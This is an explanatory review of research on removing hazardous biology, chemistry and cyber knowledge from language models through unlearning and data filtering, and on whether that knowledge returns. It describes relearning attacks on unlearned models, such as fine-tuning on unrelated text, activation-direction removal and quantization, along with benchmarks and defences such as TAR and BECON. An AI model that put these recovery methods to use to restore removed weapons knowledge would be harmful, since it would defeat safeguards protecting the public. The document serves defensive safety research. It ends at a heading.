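# Whether language models relearn or re-derive hazardous knowledge after it has been removed

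## How knowledge is removed, how it can return, and how both are measured

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, mostly from the web, and some of what they learn could help someone cause mass harm. This hazardous knowledge mostly concerns biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers can remove it in two ways. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Data filtering removes text on the chosen subject from the training data before training begins. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether the knowledge returns, and their results help show how far developers can rely on removal as a lasting safeguard.

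The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This is weaker than removing the knowledge, because the knowledge stays in the model and people keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get past the refusal. If the knowledge has been removed, a successful jailbreak can't expose it. Removal matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer can't monitor how people use the copies or recall them.

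Unlearning predates concerns about hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trace it to privacy law in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and most early methods aimed to erase particular records or facts. Erasing a whole field of expertise is a different task and is harder to check.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The model uses the last layer's activations to give every possible next token a probability. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The program then shifts all the weights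 slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

Suppose fifty documents in the training data say that Oda Lindqvist, an invented mapmaker, was born in Turku. Giving "Turku" a high probability after the words "Oda Lindqvist was born in" lowers the model's loss, so training makes many small changes to the weights that produce this result. The model has no separate entry for the fact that an engineer could look up and delete. Li and colleagues limit their unlearning method to the multilayer perceptrons, a type of block found in every layer, on the grounds that these encode a model's knowledge, but this only roughly locates any particular fact.

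### Unlearning

The ideal is easy to state. For Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the gold standard is a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained again on the original data minus the unwanted part. Training again costs too much to do routinely, so unlearning methods approximate the result by fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a comparatively small body of text. They need two collections of examples: a forget set, whose knowledge is to go, and a retain set, whose knowledge is to stay. Most methods that work by gradients then fit one formula, as *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) sets out:

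$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{f}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{r}(\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set. λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Raising λ protects general ability but may leave some of the unwanted knowledge behind, and lowering it has the opposite effect. The methods differ mainly in which forget loss they use.

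Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so that each step makes the forget text less probable. After enough steps, "Turku" is an unlikely continuation of the sentence about Lindqvist. The process has no natural stopping point, since minus the logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *UNO* (2025) describes how it can also make the model lose knowledge that its developers meant to keep, where the gradients for the forget set and the retain set overlap. Later methods such as NPO and SimNPO put a limit on the forget loss, which *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) explains as a way to contain this damage.

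RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the model's output alone and goes for the activations. Li and colleagues introduced it together with their benchmark, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods. It starts by drawing a random direction $u$ and keeping it fixed. Then it fine-tunes the model on two terms, both computed at a single layer fairly early in the network:

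$$\mathcal{L}_f = \text{mean over forget tokens of } \lVert M(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \text{mean over retain tokens of } \lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation of the model under treatment at token $t$, $M_0(t)$ is the activation of the untouched original, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The forget term moves the activations for every forget-set token towards the same meaningless target vector and usually makes them much larger. The retain term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. When the hazardous subject comes up, the later layers therefore receive large activations that carry no information about the text, and they can do little with them. When Li and colleagues tried to jailbreak a treated 34-billion-parameter model, it produced gibberish.

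RMU works well on the benchmark it was introduced with. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where blind guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam-style test of 57 subjects, fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But within MMLU, scores fell most in subjects close to the target. Computer security dropped from 65% to 45%, and virology dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, so RMU removed textbook virology along with the hazardous knowledge.

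It is less clear whether the method removed any knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a layer's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But the method changes the weights of just three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Later studies support this view, because they found that unlearned models recover the knowledge quickly when fine-tuned.

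Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, also changes activations but doesn't push them toward a fixed target. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with a version that trains low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices, at six depths of the network. The training keeps activations unchanged on retain text and, on forget text, moves them to a right angle to the original model's activations. This is meant to erase whatever later layers could use along the old direction. A stronger variant adds latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the hidden activations during fine-tuning to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model is trained to resist this.

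All three methods score success by the model's behavior on forget-set text. None of their losses contains a term for the weights that made "Turku" likely, so a modest change that blocks the signal from those weights can satisfy the forget loss as well as erasure would. Jain and colleagues (2023) call such a change a "wrapper" around capabilities that fine-tuning has hardly altered. Knowledge that is still stored in the weights but absent from ordinary use is called suppressed knowledge.

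### Data filtering

Filtering is meant to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge. In its simplest form, it removes whole documents from the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter in two stages and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the documents it kept. The first stage uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from the scientific papers in the biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms are kept without further checks, and about 92% of the pretraining documents fell into this group. The remaining 8% go to a small classifier, which estimates whether each document is about the unwanted subject. A stricter variant skips the classifier and removes all of the 8%. The two-stage procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

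Used on its own, the blocklist caught 98% of the test documents on the unwanted subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on that subject, depending on the mix of documents. The stricter filter therefore removes a good deal of harmless biology. At a 98% catch rate, it would also miss one of the fifty documents on Lindqvist.

Document filtering works poorly on long texts that mention the subject only briefly. Suppose one of the fifty is a 40-page history of Baltic cartography with a single sentence on where Lindqvist came from. A document filter must either remove the whole history or keep the sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite GPT-2 as evidence that such fragments matter. This 2019 OpenAI model was trained on English documents with an occasional French phrase, and researchers could still elicit basic French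 from it.

Their remedy is to filter individual tokens. A classifier labels every token in the data, and the training program handles the flagged ones by either loss masking or removal. Under loss masking, the model still processes the full sentence about Turku as context for what follows, but the program skips the flagged tokens when it computes the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce them. Under removal, the program also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still form some internal representation of the flagged tokens by processing them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

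Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models of 521 million parameters with filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering kept more of their biology knowledge than models trained with document filtering. Rathi and Radford also measured a compute slowdown, which is a filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to match it on the removed subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal, and both figures grew with model size. The slowdown is calculated from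 how well a model predicts medical text, and they note that loss masking interferes with this measure directly, so they also tested the largest models on medical exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two standard sets.

Filtered models also recover more slowly than unlearned ones when fine-tuned on the missing subject. This is consistent with filtered models having no stored knowledge to revive, but slow recovery alone does not prove that.

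### Four routes to a correct answer

Suppose a developer has removed Lindqvist's birthplace by either method, and the model fails the question but later answers "Turku". There are four possible explanations. The knowledge may have remained in suppressed form. Fine-tuning may have taught it again. Someone may have supplied it in context, meaning in the prompt or through a search tool, without changing the weights. Or the model may have re-derived it by reasoning from facts it kept, such as that Lindqvist was born in 1908 and that her parents ran a bakery in Turku from 1902 to 1915 and never left the city.

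| Explanation | What the tester does | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed knowledge | Fine-tunes the model on articles about rivers, none of which mentions Lindqvist | "Turku" comes back |
| Taught anew | Fine-tunes the model on a biography that gives the birthplace | "Turku" appears only after this text, and no sooner than in a model that never had the fact |
| Supplied in context | Puts the biography in the prompt and leaves the weights alone | "Turku" with the passage, failure without it, and "Bergen" if the passage has Bergen instead |
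| Re-derived | Supplies nothing, but lets the model reason before it answers | "Turku" in a model that kept the facts about the bakery, failure in one that lost them too |

The articles about rivers are the most informative training text in this scheme, because text that does not contain an answer cannot teach it. If the answer returns after such training, it must have been in the weights already. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover substantial accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data almost unrelated to the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues ran the same check with ordinary Wikipedia text. Knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden soon reappeared, but the scores of their filtered models did not change.

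Results from fine-tuning on the biography itself are harder to interpret, because the same step can revive a stored fact and teach a missing one. In either case, the return of knowledge through fine-tuning is called relearning. To help tell the two apart, the tester can compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model never trained on the fact learn it. If the unlearned model needs five examples and the other needs five hundred, some trace of the fact remained. The tester can also check facts that the biography omits. If the model again produces the name of Lindqvist's first employer, the fine-tuning text cannot have taught it.

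In-context supply is the easiest to establish, because the tester only has to remove the passage from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues did this by asking each model 1,000 questions twice, once with no supporting text ("closed-book") and once with a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt ("open-book").

Re-derivation is easily confused with suppression, because in both cases the model answers correctly without being given new information. Removing the supporting facts too would separate them cleanly, but this is laborious in a real model, and nobody can list every fact from which a given one might follow. Two other checks are easier. One is to ask for a detail the model could not have worked out, such as the house number. If the model produces it, the detail was stored. The other is to pick cases where sound reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Suppose Lindqvist's mother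 gave birth on a visit to Riga that the kept facts leave out. A model that reasons from the bakery would still answer "Turku", while a model with suppressed knowledge would answer "Riga".

The distinction matters in practice. If the knowledge was only suppressed, the removal failed. If an attacker had to teach it to the model again, the removal created extra work, which can be measured in text and computing time. An attacker who pastes the answer into the prompt already had it, and gains at most some help in using it. If the model re-derives the answer, the removal may have worked on everything it targeted but targeted too little.

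### WMDP and what its scores mean

To run any of these tests on hazardous knowledge, researchers need questions they can safely publish. Nearly all use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. For each field, they first worked out how an attacker might proceed and what knowledge the attack would require. They then asked about related knowledge (precursors, neighbouring topics and components) instead of the dangerous information itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team dropped whatever a specialist flagged as sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the rest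 against US export rules. WMDP is therefore a deliberate proxy, built in the hope that a model that fails on the related material will also fail on the dangerous material.

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, which let them test whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the proxy, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

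According to the paper that introduced the benchmark, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. O'Brien and colleagues add that actual misuse might require other abilities, such as reading images or operating tools, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. The questions have also been public since March 2024, so a model trained later may have seen them.

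Even as a test of knowledge, WMDP is flawed, because the answer options can give away the correct one. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology part. Testers usually show the model the question and all four options, then take whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable, so a model can use such patterns without knowing any biology. When the researchers showed three capable models only the options, the models still scored between 50% and 55%.

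A score close to 25%, the level expected from guessing, may indicate that a model can no longer process text on the subject, rather than that it simply doesn't know the answers. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2%, some 15 points below what someone who knows no biology would get by always choosing the longest answer. A model that lacks the knowledge but reads normally should pick up some of those points. The strictly filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues seems to do this, scoring about 40% on the full biology set, against 53% for the same model without filtering. The comparison with Zephyr-7B is loose because the models differ.

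O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the biology part. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The repair is good but incomplete, because a question stays in if even one of the three models got it wrong. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total correct answers shows that the three would still score between 27% and 34% on the remaining questions from the options alone. Some of that may be knowledge, since a well-informed model can recognise that one of the options is a true statement. On this subset the unfiltered model scores 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, which leaves little in the filtered models' scores that one could confidently call knowledge.

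The other version is a cloze test, in which the model is given only the question and the tester measures the probability it assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation. For Lindqvist that would mean four separate runs, ending in "Turku", "Bergen", "Riga" and "Gdańsk". The tester adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, divides by the answer's length so that long answers aren't penalized, and takes the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the options, it can't pick out the odd one. The cloze test leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without a visible list, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and keeps the remaining 1,076.

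Under cloze scoring, the strictly filtered model falls to 24%, which is chance. Circuit breaking lowers multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering does, but filtering lowers cloze scores slightly more. That fits the suspicion that some very low multiple-choice scores come from disruption. To check whether filtered models scored low only because they were unused to exam questions, the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice items, and both gained only about two points.

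The cloze format narrows the range of scores. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answers 72% of the full biology set correctly but only 46% of the cloze questions, and the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues reaches 36% on the cloze questions. For that model, any effect of relearning has to show up in the eleven points between 25%, the score expected from guessing, and 36%.

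## Fine-tuning models that have been unlearned

When Li and colleagues published RMU, they knew that further training could undo it, because their models regained hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on the whole forget set. But that fine-tuning could have taught the models this knowledge from scratch. Later in 2024, three groups tried to rule this out by fine-tuning on text that could not supply the answers.

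### Relearning from text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on the Harry Potter novels along with fan discussions and quiz questions, and then had it unlearn that material. When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from excerpts of the same material and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The model went back to answering "Hermione Granger".

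They ran a similar experiment on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. The relearning text never mentioned one chosen book by each author, but the model produced the missing titles again after relearning. In both experiments, the model recovered the missing name in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light, and less often the longer the unlearning had run. On TOFU, the success rate also fell after 40 steps of relearning.

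To test relearning of hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues found public web articles related to 15 WMDP questions. They had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from the articles and made sure the paragraphs answered none of the test questions. They tested models on 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. A model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before fine-tuning on the paragraphs and 6.2 afterwards, close to its level before unlearning.

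I would read the size of that jump with some care.

The grader judged how relevant and useful a reply was without an answer key. After gradient ascent the model wrote broken text, so some of the rise in scores may only reflect the return of readable sentences. With RMU, by contrast, multiple-choice scores recovered easily, but Hu and colleagues could not get an RMU model to complete sentences on the subject again.

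A small experiment with first names suggests how fine-tuning on text that lacks an answer can restore the answer. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to recite lists of common English names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned lists of male names until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on only the beginnings of those lists, cut off right after "Anthony". "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in this text, yet the model became more likely to produce it there. The model completed the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original data, in 97% of tests if it had occurred five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once.

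One proposed explanation for relearning is that unlearning lowers the probability of each token in the forget text but leaves the associations between tokens in place. This would also explain why fine-tuning on related text works best. Fine-tuning on English text ending in "Anthony" restored the unlearned pair in every test, compared with 20% of tests for lists of women's names and 9% for gibberish.

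Łucki and colleagues needed even less text. They fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition shares nothing with the forget set. One version had been unlearned with RMU and another with NPO. The third, used for comparison, had been trained with DPO, a standard way to train a model to refuse. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP.

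| Treatment | Score before fine-tuning | Score after ten examples | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed RMU more completely than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO was more resistant than RMU, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the knowledge in all three versions. Łucki and colleagues call the retain examples unrelated. The examples don't contain the answers, but their subject is less clearly unrelated, since a retain set for this field typically covers general biology. Even so, ten examples are far too few to teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions.

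### A test built on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed the most careful of these experiments. They start by defining removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, θ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

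$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had started in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would look the same, apart from the random variation in any training run. Someone who examined them could learn nothing about the year.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts chosen so that knowing one does not help anyone guess another, such as that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. They randomly divide the facts into a training set T and a test set V, and unlearn both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on the correct answers in T and tests it on V.

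A model can't learn anything about the Spanish throne from Pac-Man's release date, so if it scores well above chance on V after training on T, the answers must already have been in its weights. Training on T weakens whatever kept the model from answering such questions, and because the same unlearning had covered V, the model can answer the questions in V again too.

The argument depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger checked this with a set of invented people and randomly chosen birth years. They ran the attack on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, a few points above guessing, though picking the best of several runs tends to inflate a result slightly.

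The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a cleaned version of WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, and removing those that looked like duplicates or tests of skill cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Each set had five parts of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. The attack trained the model on the 628 facts in T, going through them six times.

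Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They unlearned from plain sentences but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method that had merely blocked one format would not pass. They also limited the loss of accuracy on retained knowledge to 5%. Their measure of success for the attack is

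$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after training on T}}$$

Suppose the original model, after training on T, answers 110 of the 157 test questions correctly, or 70%. The unlearned model gets 47 right before the attack (30%) and 99 after it (63%). The recovery rate is 99/110, or 90%.

This measure counts correct guesses as recovery, so pure guessing in the example would get about 39 questions right and give a recovery rate of 35%. We can correct for this by assuming that a model knows $k$ answers and guesses the rest, so that it gets $k + (157-k)/4$ right. The original model then knows about 94 of the facts, and the unlearned model knows about 10 before the attack and 80 after it. The attack restored about 70 facts that were not in its training text, and the corrected recovery rate is about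 85%.

In the experiments, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on every set of pretrained facts. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and the attack still recovered most of the dates. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore can't be the main reason the methods leave so much of the targeted knowledge in the model.

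The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the model had to learn by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to the rate from guessing alone, which would be 26% if the model had learned about 98% of the birthdays, as it did in a related experiment. Those two methods may really have removed most of the birthdays.

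In an earlier version of the paper, Deeb and Roger reported that the attack also recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found some in the list and replaced them, and the result reversed. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to erase because models store them more superficially than facts learned in pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which test unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, overstate how durable unlearning is for hazardous knowledge, which models learn in pretraining.

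Deeb and Roger also tried the attack on a model that they knew still stored the facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of those birthdays, so the weights that held the facts never changed during unlearning. Afterward, the model scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% on those it was meant to keep, so the unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general. The attack quickly raised the score on the birthdays it was meant to forget from 35% to 83%.

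A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they were only hidden. If a method hid each fact in a different place, training on the facts in T might undo only the changes that hid T, and the held-out facts in V would look erased when they weren't. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't be used to check whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. Much of the worry about misuse concerns skills and procedures, where knowing one part often helps with the next.

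### What the weights and activations show

Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the model. According to Łucki and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lynch and others probed internal activations and extracted knowledge at similar rates from an original and an unlearned model. Łucki and colleagues got less clear results with RMU when they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. At the best layer, the original Zephyr-7B scored 66.2% on the biology questions and the RMU version scored 31.8%.

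The RMU model still had the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues compared its activations with the original model's, found the direction at each layer along which they differed most consistently, and removed that direction while the RMU model was running. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original, with no change to its weights. Separately, switching off the 0.9% of weights chosen for their part in the suppression raised the score to 54%. Neither step could have added knowledge of biology. Deeb and Roger point out that a probe reads only activations and can miss what the weights contain. RMU fills the activations with noise on the questions that a tester would ask.

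Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can also bring unlearned knowledge back. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) credit this finding to Zhang and colleagues in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. It probably happens because unlearning changes many weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. For example, if unlearning shifts a weight from 0.4312 to 0.4298, both values round to 0.43 at two decimals.

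In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the speed of recovery. They use principal component analysis to find the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor directions account for the rest. Gradient ascent and the other unlearning methods they examined mostly changed the activations along the dominant directions. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while changes along minor directions were more durable.

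Their theory predicts this pattern. With $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance along direction $k$, $T_r$ for the number of relearning steps and $c$ for a positive constant, the share of the change that relearning reverses is roughly

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant direction and 0.005 for a minor one with a hundredth of the variance, ten steps of relearning reverse 99% of the change along the dominant direction and 5% along the minor one. By the same formula, a thousand steps would reverse 99% of the minor change. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this won't happen, because the training signals along minor directions differ from example to example and cancel out. Both arguments rest on a linear approximation of training, which is least reliable over long runs.

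### Attempts at a remedy

Some defences are designed to make the model hard to fine-tune on the dangerous subject. The best known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks fail. Deeb and Roger note that the original TAR paper showed that it was vulnerable to fine-tuning with small adapters, and Łucki and colleagues say that it stops some fine-tuning attacks but does nothing against others.

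*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, a method intended to slow the attacker's training directly. One step of gradient descent lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so BECON makes the gradient on harmful data small. An attacker could respond with a higher learning rate, but each step overshoots if the rate exceeds a limit set by the largest curvature of the loss. BECON therefore also increases the largest curvature and reduces the smallest, so that no single learning rate works well in every direction.

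In one experiment, researchers unlearned Zephyr-7B with NPO, both alone and combined with BECON, then retrained the models on examples from the WMDP biology forget set. After 60 examples, accuracy on the biology questions rose to 63% with NPO alone, about where Zephyr-7B stood before unlearning. With BECON added, it reached 36%, eleven points above guessing. The researchers reported these results as unlearning effectiveness (one minus accuracy), which was 0.37 for NPO alone and 0.64 with BECON. Because the examples came from the forget set, the experiment measures only how hard it is to restore the removed knowledge.

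A larger attack might well close that gap. Nguyen and colleagues ran longer attacks on safety training, using harmful instructions instead of unlearned facts, and counted how many replies to malicious prompts a moderation model flagged as harmful. They compared BECON with TAR and with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
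|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| 20 | 55% | 16% | 27% |
| 50 | 55% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 | 55% | 56% | 53% |

By 100 passes, the three defences are within about three points of each other. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Similarly, Deeb and Roger had already found that, with enough tuning of the attack, they could get a model protected by RepNoise to the same accuracy as an unprotected one.

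Sharpness-aware training, which Fan and colleagues proposed for unlearning in 2025, changes the unlearning itself. It looks for weights that keep the knowledge hidden even after small changes, on the theory that an attacker must then change them more to recover it. When Xiao and colleagues compared it with their own method, it reduced relearning slightly in some settings and not in others, and it often lowered general ability. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence, since they had an interest in their own method doing better.

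Layered unlearning is based on the idea that ordinary unlearning installs one shared block, which fine-tuning on any part of the forgotten material can remove. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) try to install several blocks by unlearning in stages. They split the forget set into groups, say A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model on B should remove the blocks that cover B but not the one that covers only A.

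Layered unlearning limited relearning in only one direction. In a toy task with two groups of points to classify, A and B, relearning B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A restored accuracy on B almost completely after either method. A layered version of RMU had the same one-way effect on Zephyr-7B. A developer could therefore put the most dangerous material in the first group, but an attacker who obtains some of that material can recover much of the rest.

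Qian and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary text is a stronger attack than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Against plain RMU, it recovered about 5% more on average. Against layered RMU, the difference was 10% when the attacker trained on later groups and tested on earlier ones, where the protection was supposed to be strongest. Results from question-based attacks, including Deeb and Roger's, may therefore understate what an attacker can recover.

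Minor-component unlearning, the method of Xiao and colleagues, follows from their diagnosis. Before computing the forget loss, it removes the dominant directions from the activations, so that the unlearning has to work mainly on the minor ones. They tested it alone and together with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that strips dominant components from the gradients. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the output of each multilayer perceptron to a right angle with the original, much as circuit breaking does with activations. These are the scores after an attack of Deeb and Roger's kind:

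| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning or attack | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| With minor-component unlearning | 57.5% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| With both | 26.4% | 31.6% |

The combination ends up barely above guessing on biology, and MMLU falls by less than a point. This is the strongest published result among the methods discussed here, but most of the improvement comes from CIR, since minor-component unlearning alone gains only one to four points. Xiao and colleagues also report how much the score rises during the attack, which makes their addition look better than the final scores do. The addition cuts the rise on cybersecurity from 17.0 points to 5.7, but partly because the model with CIR alone started at 20.2%, below guessing, and so had more room to rise.

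Distillation avoids reusing the old weights by training a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. Lee and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes unlearning more robust. If the outputs no longer reveal the hazardous knowledge, a student that starts from random weights has no obvious way to acquire it, even if the unlearned model still stores it. An attacker would then have to teach it to the student from scratch. The drawbacks are that a new model has to be trained and that the student can still learn any hazardous knowledge the outputs reveal.

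The attacks in these studies were small. The comparison between NPO and BECON used at most 60 examples. Deeb and Roger trained on 628 short questions six times, or fewer than 400,000 tokens if each question is about 100 tokens long. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject, roughly 800 times as many. The small size of the attacks hardly matters for ordinary unlearning, which fails against them anyway. But a defence that survives them has only been shown to resist a small amount of fine-tuning.

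### Recovery or repair

A rising score after fine-tuning can also mean that unlearning had damaged the model's general abilities and that a little training on clean text repaired them. In that case, the biology knowledge was still in the weights, and the low score before fine-tuning was not evidence of targeted forgetting.

Ataee and Triantafillou's TRIAGE framework helps identify such cases. It measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight before and after unlearning, and reports the relative change for the forget set, for neighbouring material that the model should keep, and for general text. If sensitivity hardly changes on any of them, TRIAGE classes the unlearning as a no-op. If it changes about as much on general text as on the forget set, the unlearning is classed as globally destructive. Cases in between are "partially localized" if sensitivity changes more on the forget set than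 on the neighbouring material, and "collateral dominant" if it doesn't.

They applied it to 12 unlearning methods on four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP, three of the methods were no-ops. RMU changed the forget set by 7.05%, the neighbouring material by 6.04% and general text by 0.24%, so it counted as partially localized. A variant, Adaptive-RMU, changed the neighbouring material slightly more than the forget set and was classed as collateral-dominant. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the difference between the two labels means little here. The contrast with general text is much clearer and fits RMU's uneven losses on MMLU.

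Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large change in these measures does not prove that the knowledge is gone, but their three-way split is still useful for relearning experiments. If fine-tuning raises forget-set scores while general ability stays the same, it has undone a targeted suppression. If general ability rises by a similar amount, the fine-tuning has mostly repaired a damaged model.

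## Fine-tuning models trained on filtered data

If a data filter has worked, the model has to learn the subject during fine-tuning, because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover and no unlearning damage to repair. Researchers can measure how much training that takes. The experiment is expensive because it needs at least two models trained from scratch, one with the filter and one without. O'Brien and colleagues ran it with models of 6.9 billion parameters, when other openly documented work on filtering for safety had used models with fewer than 2 billion.

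### The Deep Ignorance models

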